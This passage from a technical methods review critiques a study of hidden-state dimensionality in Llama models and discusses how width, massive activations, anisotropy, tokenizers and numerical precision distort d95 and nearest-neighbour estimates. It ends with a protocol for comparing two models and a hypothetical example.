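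The full spectra would settle whether the ceiling is real. The relevant value is the cumulative fraction of variance at component 500, for maths in both models and law at 8B. If it is, say, 0.85, the ceiling is real, and continuing the sum until it crosses 0.95 gives the true d95. If it is just under 0.95 and reaches 0.95 at component 501 in all three clouds, the inference of a ceiling is wrong. The same check at component 50 would test the local values.

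Recomputing global d95 would take little processing, because it needs only one pass through the model per prompt and no generated text. The models and datasets are publicly available, but an exact replication would also need the prompt wording and the list of sampled opinions.

### What would change, and what would survive

If the inference is right, 501 means "more than 500" and 51 means "more than 50".

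The results would then not show that maths is invariant. The true values could be 700 for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger, and the program would still have returned 501 for both. Anderson uses this "perfect scale invariance" as the main contrast with law, and attributes the difference between law and science to law being a closed system of rules and science being open-ended. The science values don't depend on the ceiling, but the maths values can't be used as evidence for any account of which subjects change with scale.

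In law, d95 would still have fallen, but by an unknown amount. The reported 45% would be a minimum. If the starting value were 600 instead of 501, the fall to 274 would be 54%, and if it were 2,000, the fall would be 86%. This assumes that the two models' global values came from the same prompts and processing. The jump in local d95 gives some reason to check that assumption.

The evidence for the tenfold untangling is even weaker. At 8B, both the numerator and the denominator of law's ratio would be capped, so the true ratio could be well above or below 9.82. If the true values were 1,000 and 278, for example, it would be 3.6. Science gives a cleaner test because only its local value at 8B looks capped. If that value were really 228, as at 70B, the ratio would have gone from 1.04 to 1.03, and almost all of the reported fall from 4.65 would come from a change of settings.

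This explanation fits a sentence about legal reasoning in the paper's discussion, where Anderson gives the ratio as about 0.98 at 70B "versus ~1.1 at 8B". In the results section, the 8B ratio for law is 9.82. The 1.1 might come from a run without the limit of 50, or it might be the ratio for code, copied by mistake. If 1.1 is correct for law, there was almost no untangling.

The global values for science and code, the 274 for law at 70B and the four local values above 51 would not change. Neither would the Levina-Bickel estimates, because they don't use principal components. But any problem with the 501 would affect some of the supporting evidence for crystallization, because two of the four measures that Anderson shows improving for law with scale are calculated from global d95. The four are alignment, clustering, compactness and the inverse of the global-to-local ratio. Compactness is defined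 as $1 - d_{95}/550$, and the ratio also contains global d95.

Alignment measures whether the answers move in the same overall direction from the last prompt token's state to the last generated token's state, and it does not depend on d95. In law it rose from 0.72 to 0.94 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.14 to 0.30). An answer that finishes within the 512-token limit ends with a special end marker, while a longer one is cut off mid-sentence. If the larger model finished more of its legal answers, more of its final states would belong to that marker, and this would raise alignment. The maths results are compatible with this explanation, since solutions to grade-school problems usually fit within the limit and alignment was 0.95 to 0.96 in both models. Comparing only finished answers would test it.

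Anderson also reports that the cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in all eight conditions, and calls this a universal constant. That value is close to the −0.5 that independent draws from any distribution would give. Anderson's proposed cause, a tug-of-war between attention and MLPs, also fits poorly, because attention and MLPs alternate within the layers as the model processes one token, whereas the steps run from one token to the next at the final layer.

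### Prompt counts and a flat cloud

Global d95 closely follows the number of prompts. It is lowest for code, with 164 prompts, higher for science, with 500, and highest for law and maths, with thousands. The number of prompts also limits how high d95 can go, to 155 for code and 475 for science. Code reached 74% of its ceiling at 8B and 59% at 70B, while science reached only 50%. Relative to these ceilings, science is more compact than code, although Anderson describes code as occupying the most compact space and connects this with a small set of distinct programming strategies. Drawing 164 prompts at random from every subject and recomputing d95 would give a fairer comparison.

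The prompt counts can't explain a change between the two models within one subject, since both models received the same number, but they do affect the global-to-local ratio. A flat cloud with no tangling can give almost any ratio, although Anderson treats a ratio of 1 as the mark of a perfectly flat manifold. If every state, whether it starts an answer or comes from the middle of one, were an independent draw from the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian cloud used earlier as a null model, an answer of 500 states would have a local d95 of about 450. Global d95 would be about 2,730 with 5,000 prompts and about 150 with 164 prompts, giving ratios of about 6 and about one-third.

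Answer length matters for the same reason. An answer needs at least 293 states to have a local d95 of 278, so at least half of the 70B model's legal answers must have been that long. The lower local values for code may partly reflect shorter answers.

### Missing intervals and mismatched models

Anderson calls the fall in d95 for law an extreme outlier, "statistically separable" from the changes in science and maths. The data can't support that description, because there are four subjects, the study gives confidence intervals for the change in alignment but not for d95, and both maths values may be ceilings.

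Resampling the prompts with replacement, the usual way to get an interval, would work poorly here because a resample of 500 prompts contains only about 316 different ones, which lowers the ceiling on d95 from 475 to about 300. Subsamples without repeats avoid this problem. *Intention Collapse* recomputes the participation ratio on such subsamples of 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200 items. It also compares the trends with TwoNN and Levina-Bickel estimates, and its author released the code. None of this requires more computation than the original measurement.

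The models differ in version as well as size, since the smaller is Llama 3 and the larger is Llama 3.1. This could matter most in law, because Supreme Court opinions often run to many thousands of words, and Llama 3 was built for texts of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3.1. The paper's description of its method doesn't mention shortening long opinions. If some of them exceeded the smaller model's limit, its hidden states for those prompts could be erratic, which might raise d95. The maths, science and programming prompts are far too short to cause this problem, so it would affect only law, the subject with the largest reported change. Running Llama-3.1-8B on the same opinions would separate the effect of version from that of size, and comparing the models only on short opinions would test the effect of length.

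The discussion section also refers to the science questions as GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, while the methods section lists 500 questions from GPQA. A d95 of 237 requires at least 250 prompts, so the cloud must have included questions from outside Diamond.

### Limitations the author concedes

Anderson acknowledges that the study covers only one family of models and only English text. With two model sizes, it can't distinguish a sudden transition from gradual compression, though it uses the vocabulary of phase transitions. Anderson also acknowledges that the results are correlations, and that the datasets differ in size, difficulty and answer format, which may account for some of the differences between subjects. Anderson does not discuss how the number of prompts limits d95.

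The paper offers two interpretations of crystallization and says the data can't fully distinguish them. The larger model may have learned the structure of legal argument so well that it no longer needs to explore alternatives, or it may encode the same information more efficiently. Anderson leans towards the first, citing a small network trained to predict an answer's final state from its starting state. On simpler legal classification tasks, a decoder applied to the predicted states was right 63.6% of the time, 10 percentage points above the baselines.

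But this network learned from the 8B model, in which legal reasoning had supposedly not crystallized. The abstract presents the 63.6% as a result for "crystalline legal reasoning", yet the paper leaves the test on the 70B model to future work. The experiment therefore shows that some final states are predictable without crystallization, but it can't show whether crystallization makes them more predictable.

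Anderson also suggests that developers could compress legal models aggressively, because 274 dimensions account for 95% of the variance. That figure describes one token position at one layer, and it does not show whether the 70B model's legal answers depend on the other 7,918 dimensions.

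## Comparing models of different size and family

The number of principal components needed to describe a language model's hidden states (d95) grows almost in proportion to the model's width, while nearest-neighbour estimates rise only slowly. A difference in d95 between two models of different width is therefore expected. A few very large coordinates can reverse this difference, because their share of the variance differs greatly between models.

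### How dimension changes with width

The best evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who used seven Pythia models trained on the same data, with hidden widths from 128 to 5,120. They measured the dimension of last-token states with TwoNN and with d99, the number of components that hold 99% of the variance. They averaged each measure over the layers and fitted a straight line to these averages as a function of width.

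On 17-word sequences from the Pile, d99 grew by 0.81 for every extra coordinate, with a correlation of 0.999. On sentences from an artificial grammar, it grew by 0.36 to 0.46 per coordinate. The TwoNN estimate on the Pile grew by only 0.0017 per coordinate.

Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is robust to width, but the slope is small partly because the estimates themselves are small. Between widths of 128 and 5,120, the estimated dimension rises by almost 9, which is large for estimates on the order of ten, and the increase was statistically significant. For normal sentences from the grammar, the slopes did not differ significantly from zero, although seven models are too few to rule out a modest trend. TwoNN also underestimates high dimensions more than low ones, which would make any real increase look smaller.

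Other surveys are consistent with this slow growth. Joshi and colleagues found similar ranges of intrinsic dimension in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports its peak estimates as 1–3% of the hidden width, but this percentage falls in wider models mainly because the width grows. Dividing by the width makes sense for d95 but not for a nearest-neighbour estimate.

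The idealised $1/k$ spectrum shows why d95 grows with width. Suppose a model of width 8,192 has the same first 4,096 eigenvalues as a narrower model, followed by 4,096 smaller ones that continue the pattern. These extra weak directions raise d95 from 2,626 to 5,072, but they raise the participation ratio only from 48 to 56.

Intrinsic dimension depends on more than width. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) compared Bloom-1.1B with TinyLlama-1.1B, which have about the same number of parameters. TinyLlama had the higher TwoNN estimate, both at its peak during training and at the end. It is also wider (2,048 against 1,536), has a much smaller vocabulary and trained on almost nine times as many tokens, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference raised the estimate.

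### Form and meaning

Lee and colleagues also asked which measure tracks meaning and which tracks surface form. Their grammar fills a fixed sentence pattern with words from 12 categories of 50 words each. In one version, the words vary independently, which they count as 12 degrees of freedom. In the others, groups of two, three or four neighbouring words always occur together, which leaves 6, 4 or 3 degrees of freedom. They also shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary.

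Both measures rose with the degrees of freedom, but shuffling lowered TwoNN and raised d99. The researchers then measured each dataset's surface complexity by compressing it with gzip. In seven of nine models, the rank correlation between compressed size and d99 was at least 0.86. For TwoNN, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.05. The researchers conclude that linear dimension reflects form and intrinsic dimension reflects meaning. Training results support this, since shuffling began to collapse the TwoNN differences between datasets at about step 1,000, when scores on language tasks also began to rise.

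The gzip correlations add less than they seem to, because they use only eight datasets per model and reflect the same effect as the shuffling result. Among the four unshuffled datasets, TwoNN estimates rise with surface complexity. The overall correlation is near zero because shuffled text is harder to compress but has lower TwoNN estimates.

Shuffling also changes the final word. Every normal sentence ends in one of 50 occupations, so about 200 of the 10,000 states come from each occupation. A shuffled sentence can end in any of its words, so only about 12 states come from a typical noun or adjective. Osman and colleagues found that local estimates fall when each final word has fewer states. A greater variety of final words could also easily raise d99. Both effects match the reported changes. Shuffling every word except the last would keep the final words the same. The change in final words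 can't explain the whole result for intrinsic dimension, because Cheng and colleagues also found lower estimates for shuffled ordinary text, where the final word varies in both versions.

The participation ratio, like d95, can be close to 1 for a long, thin two-dimensional ribbon, so it can be lower than the intrinsic dimension. Lee and colleagues dismissed the participation ratio as nonsensical because it was often lower than TwoNN, and linear dimension can't be lower than intrinsic dimension. But that rule applies only to the number of directions needed to contain the entire cloud.

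### Random and trained networks

Some of these patterns exist before training. Pythia's dimension estimates already rose with the degrees of freedom in the grammar when its weights were still random, for both normal and shuffled sentences. A model with random weights evidently preserves some of the variety in its input.

A transformer's hidden states can also become low-dimensional when its layers are untrained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the input and output embeddings and left the layers between them random. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these networks solved four tasks perfectly, including addition modulo 199. With a width of 16, they got only 1.3% of the additions right, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained network of that width. They found that the trained embeddings steered the hidden states into low-dimensional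 subspaces in which the random layers already computed something useful. A low dimension is therefore weak evidence that a model's layers have learned to compress.

### When one direction holds 96% of the variance

Pythia-160M was an exception in Lee and colleagues' results. On shuffled sentences, d99 was below 50 in the model's middle layers, and the correlation between d99 and compressed size was −0.50. They traced this to a few coordinates with unusually large values. Raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% weakened the effect.

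One very long state can cause the same collapse, as in the earlier example with a thousand short states. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound for the first direction's share in such cases. Let $M$ be the squared length of one exceptional state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The first singular direction holds at least as much as the direction of the exceptional state, so its share is at least

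$$\frac{M}{M+R}.$$

In Llama-3-8B, the state of the start marker is normally about 100 times as long as the others. For a text of 512 tokens, the share is then at least $10{,}000/10{,}511$, or 95%. The theorem uses uncentred states, but centring hardly changes the result for one outlier among hundreds. To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the first MLP's update to that token. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

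*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a case in GPT-2 where the first component held 96.7% of the variance over 9,811 token states. To see what this does to d95, take a cloud of width 4,096 in which one direction holds 96%, and the other 4,095 share the remaining 4% in proportion to $1/k$. The first direction alone passes the threshold, so d95 is 1. If $v$ is that direction as a unit vector and $X$ is the centred cloud, we can remove it by computing

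$$X' = X - Xvv^{\top}$$

and then recalculating the shares from the new, smaller total. d95 rises to 2,625.

| Share of first direction | d95 | d99 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1 | 444 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 49 | 1,684 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1,684 | 3,429 | 3.9 |
| Direction removed | 2,625 | 3,747 | 48 |

The other 4,095 directions have the same relative sizes in every row. Two models could therefore have d95 values of 1 and 1,684 even if they differ only in the strength of one direction.

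Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem in some models. In GPT-2, it reduced the first component's share from 96.7% to 3.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, without an added start marker, the share fell only from 98.2% to 91.3%. Gemma-2-2B never had the problem, and its share was 8.8% before and 8.7% after. Removing the first component works in all three models, but that component may carry information the model uses. The safest approach is to report the component's share and give d95 both with and without it.

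TwoNN is less sensitive to a few extreme states, but it can still miss other directions when one direction dominates the variation across the whole cloud.

### Very large activations in current models

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest activation in 27 versions of recent open models, using the same 5,000 texts for each. The maximum was 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 696,320 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B.

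Within a family, the largest activation usually grew with model size. In Qwen2.5, it was 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters, 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same trend in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. A larger model could therefore have a lower d95 just because its largest activations have grown.

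Architecture can matter more than size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its parameters, had a maximum of 1,512, while the dense Qwen3-32B reached 35,328. But there were only two such pairs, and the models in each pair may also have been trained differently.

These maxima show where d95 might be distorted, but not by how much. For example, a coordinate with the same huge value in every state contributes no variance after centring. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the first token's state points in almost the same direction for every input once its norm has jumped. A cloud of last-token states excludes the first token, but very large activations can still distort it in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, where they occur in every token's state.

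The final layer also has outlier coordinates. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that most of them are not outliers in earlier layers, and links them to a tendency to predict frequent words. A final-layer d95 may therefore partly reflect differences between prompts in how strongly the model predicts a common word next.

### States that crowd around one direction

Hidden states are anisotropic if they point in some directions more than others. Researchers often measure this by the average cosine between random pairs of states. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports values above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model tested. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 in several Qwen models, even for unrelated questions.

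If all states have length $\ell$ and their mean is $m$, the average cosine between independent pairs is $\|m\|^2/\ell^2$. If the average cosine is 0.85, the mean accounts for 85% of the squared length, and centring removes that share.

The mean can also grow with depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the states of each token type and finds the centre of those averages. In GPT-2, the centre's distance from the origin grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. At the last layer, the averages were typically 0.3 times that distance from the centre, so the centre accounted for about 92% of their squared length. Without centring, d95 could fall with depth just because the states as a whole had moved away from the origin.

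Nearest-neighbour estimates need centring only if the program uses cosine distances.

Razzhigaev and colleagues use "anisotropy" differently, to mean the first principal component's share of the variance after centring. This share was highest in the middle layers of the generative models they tested. Centring can't correct this kind of anisotropy, because it is measured on data that have already been centred.

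Vector length is a problem only when it varies within a point cloud. To check whether a few long vectors determine the result, one can repeat the measurement with all states scaled to the same length.

### Other mismatches between models

| Mismatch | Estimators affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden width | d95 and d99 strongly, the others less | Report the count and its share of the width |
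| Tokenizer | All | End texts at the same complete word and match the variety of final tokens |
| Number of layers | All | Compare whole curves by relative depth |
| Instruction tuning | All, with the clearest risk for linear measures in late layers | Compare base models with base models, on identical text |
| Numerical precision | Mainly nearest-neighbour estimates at small scales | Use the same format and repeat a sample in 32-bit |

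**Tokenizers.** TinyLlama has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Bloom has 250,680, so TinyLlama will often split words that Bloom keeps whole. The occupations in Lee and colleagues' sentences include "biologist", "geologist" and "sociologist". One tokenizer may give all three the same last piece, while another gives each its own token. The same sentences would then have different numbers of distinct final tokens, and the switch from local to global neighbourhoods would happen at a different scale. If the cloud includes all tokens, the tokenizer also changes the number of points. Keeping only the last piece of each word gives both models one state per word.

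Chen and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning. The maximum activation fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the 32-billion-parameter model but hardly changed in the two smaller ones. The changes were mostly in late layers, where many studies measure dimension.

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 700,000, the values it can store are 4,096 apart, so rounding could shift the coordinate of 696,320 recorded in Gemma 3 (exactly 170 × 4,096) by up to 2,048. The median coordinate in the same state is only 31, and a vector with all 5,376 coordinates of that size would have a length of about 2,300. The rounding error in one coordinate could therefore be almost as large as the rest of the vector, which could easily change which states are neighbours. Converting the states to 32-bit afterwards does not restore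 the lost digits.

The risk is greater if a researcher runs the larger model in 8-bit precision to save memory. If all activations share one scale, a maximum of 22,144 gives steps of about 174, which would round more than half of the coordinates in that state of Qwen2.5-32B to zero. In a test of this kind, Chen and colleagues found larger errors where the maxima were larger.

### A protocol for comparing two models

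1. **Use the same texts.** Give both models the same $N$ texts, with the same final words and the same number of texts per word. Check that both tokenizers keep those words distinct.
2. **Record every layer.** Use the same precision and the same prompt format. Plot the results by relative depth, and keep the state before the final normalisation separate from the state after it.
3. **Keep the full spectrum.** Centre the states and report the first component's share, the participation ratio and the counts at 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. Repeat these without the first component.
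4. **Estimate intrinsic dimension at several scales.** Run GRIDE with neighbours 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 8, and so on, and mark where the neighbourhoods begin to include other final words.
5. **Vary the number of texts.** Plot each estimate at $N/8$, $N/4$, $N/2$ and $N$.
6. **Calculate an interval for the difference.** Repeat the comparison on five separate sets of texts. Both models read the same texts, so each set gives one difference. An approximate 95% interval is the mean of the five differences plus or minus 1.24 times their standard deviation.
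7. **Run the null models.** Measure shuffled texts that keep their final word, an untrained copy of each network, and Gaussian points with the same spectrum as the hidden states.

The three null models test different explanations. If two models differ just as much on shuffled text, the difference doesn't depend on sentence meaning. If their untrained copies differ in the same way, the architecture could be responsible. The Gaussian cloud shows what a nearest-neighbour estimator returns for data with the same variance spectrum but no curves or clusters. If the estimate is 14 for both the hidden states and the Gaussian points, it adds no evidence of structure beyond the spectrum. Karasan's objection to column shuffling doesn't apply to the Gaussian cloud, because the cloud's spectrum doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

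### A hypothetical comparison

Suppose a researcher compares a 4,096-wide model with an 8,192-wide model from the same family. There are 20,000 texts in each set, with 100 final words and 200 texts per word. GRIDE stays local up to neighbours 64 and 128. At half depth, the results are as follows. (The linear values come from exact $1/k$ spectra with one added direction, so they ignore sampling error. The GRIDE values are invented.)

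| Measure | 4,096-wide | 8,192-wide |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share | 60% | 96% |
| d95 | 1,348 | 1 |
| d95 without the first component | 2,625 | 5,072 |
| The same, as a share of width | 64% | 62% |
| Participation ratio without the first component | 48 | 56 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 64 and 128 | 14 | 15 |

The larger model's states are not compressed in general, although the raw d95 alone suggests that they lie almost on a line. The rest of the table shows that one direction is stronger and the remaining variance fills about the same share of a wider space. The researcher should report the stronger direction because it is a real difference.

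If d95 without the first component were instead 1,300 in the wider model, it would be half that of the narrower model, when we would expect it to be almost twice as high. To count as a difference in linear dimension, the gap should also appear at the other thresholds and over a range of relative depths, and the interval for the difference should exclude zero. The gap should persist after we remove a few more components, in case the wider model has several outlier directions. The curves against $N$ should be nearly flat, or at least not moving towards each other. If the gap were much smaller on shuffled text and absent from untrained copies, it would probably reflect how the trained models process sentences.

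A rise in the GRIDE estimate from 14 to 20 would not be surprising. Lee and colleagues' line for TwoNN on the Pile predicts about 7 more dimensions for 4,096 more coordinates, although applying it here means extrapolating beyond their widest model and to another estimator. A fall from 14 to 9 would go against that trend. It would count as a difference if it also appeared at neighbouring scales and if GRIDE estimates were clearly different for artificial clouds of about those dimensions with 20,000 points.

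Even then, the researcher could not attribute the difference to size, because two models usually differ in other ways too, as the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models in Anderson's comparison do. Isolating the effect of size would require models of several sizes trained on the same data, as in Pythia, and preferably several training runs at each size to show how much the estimates vary by chance.
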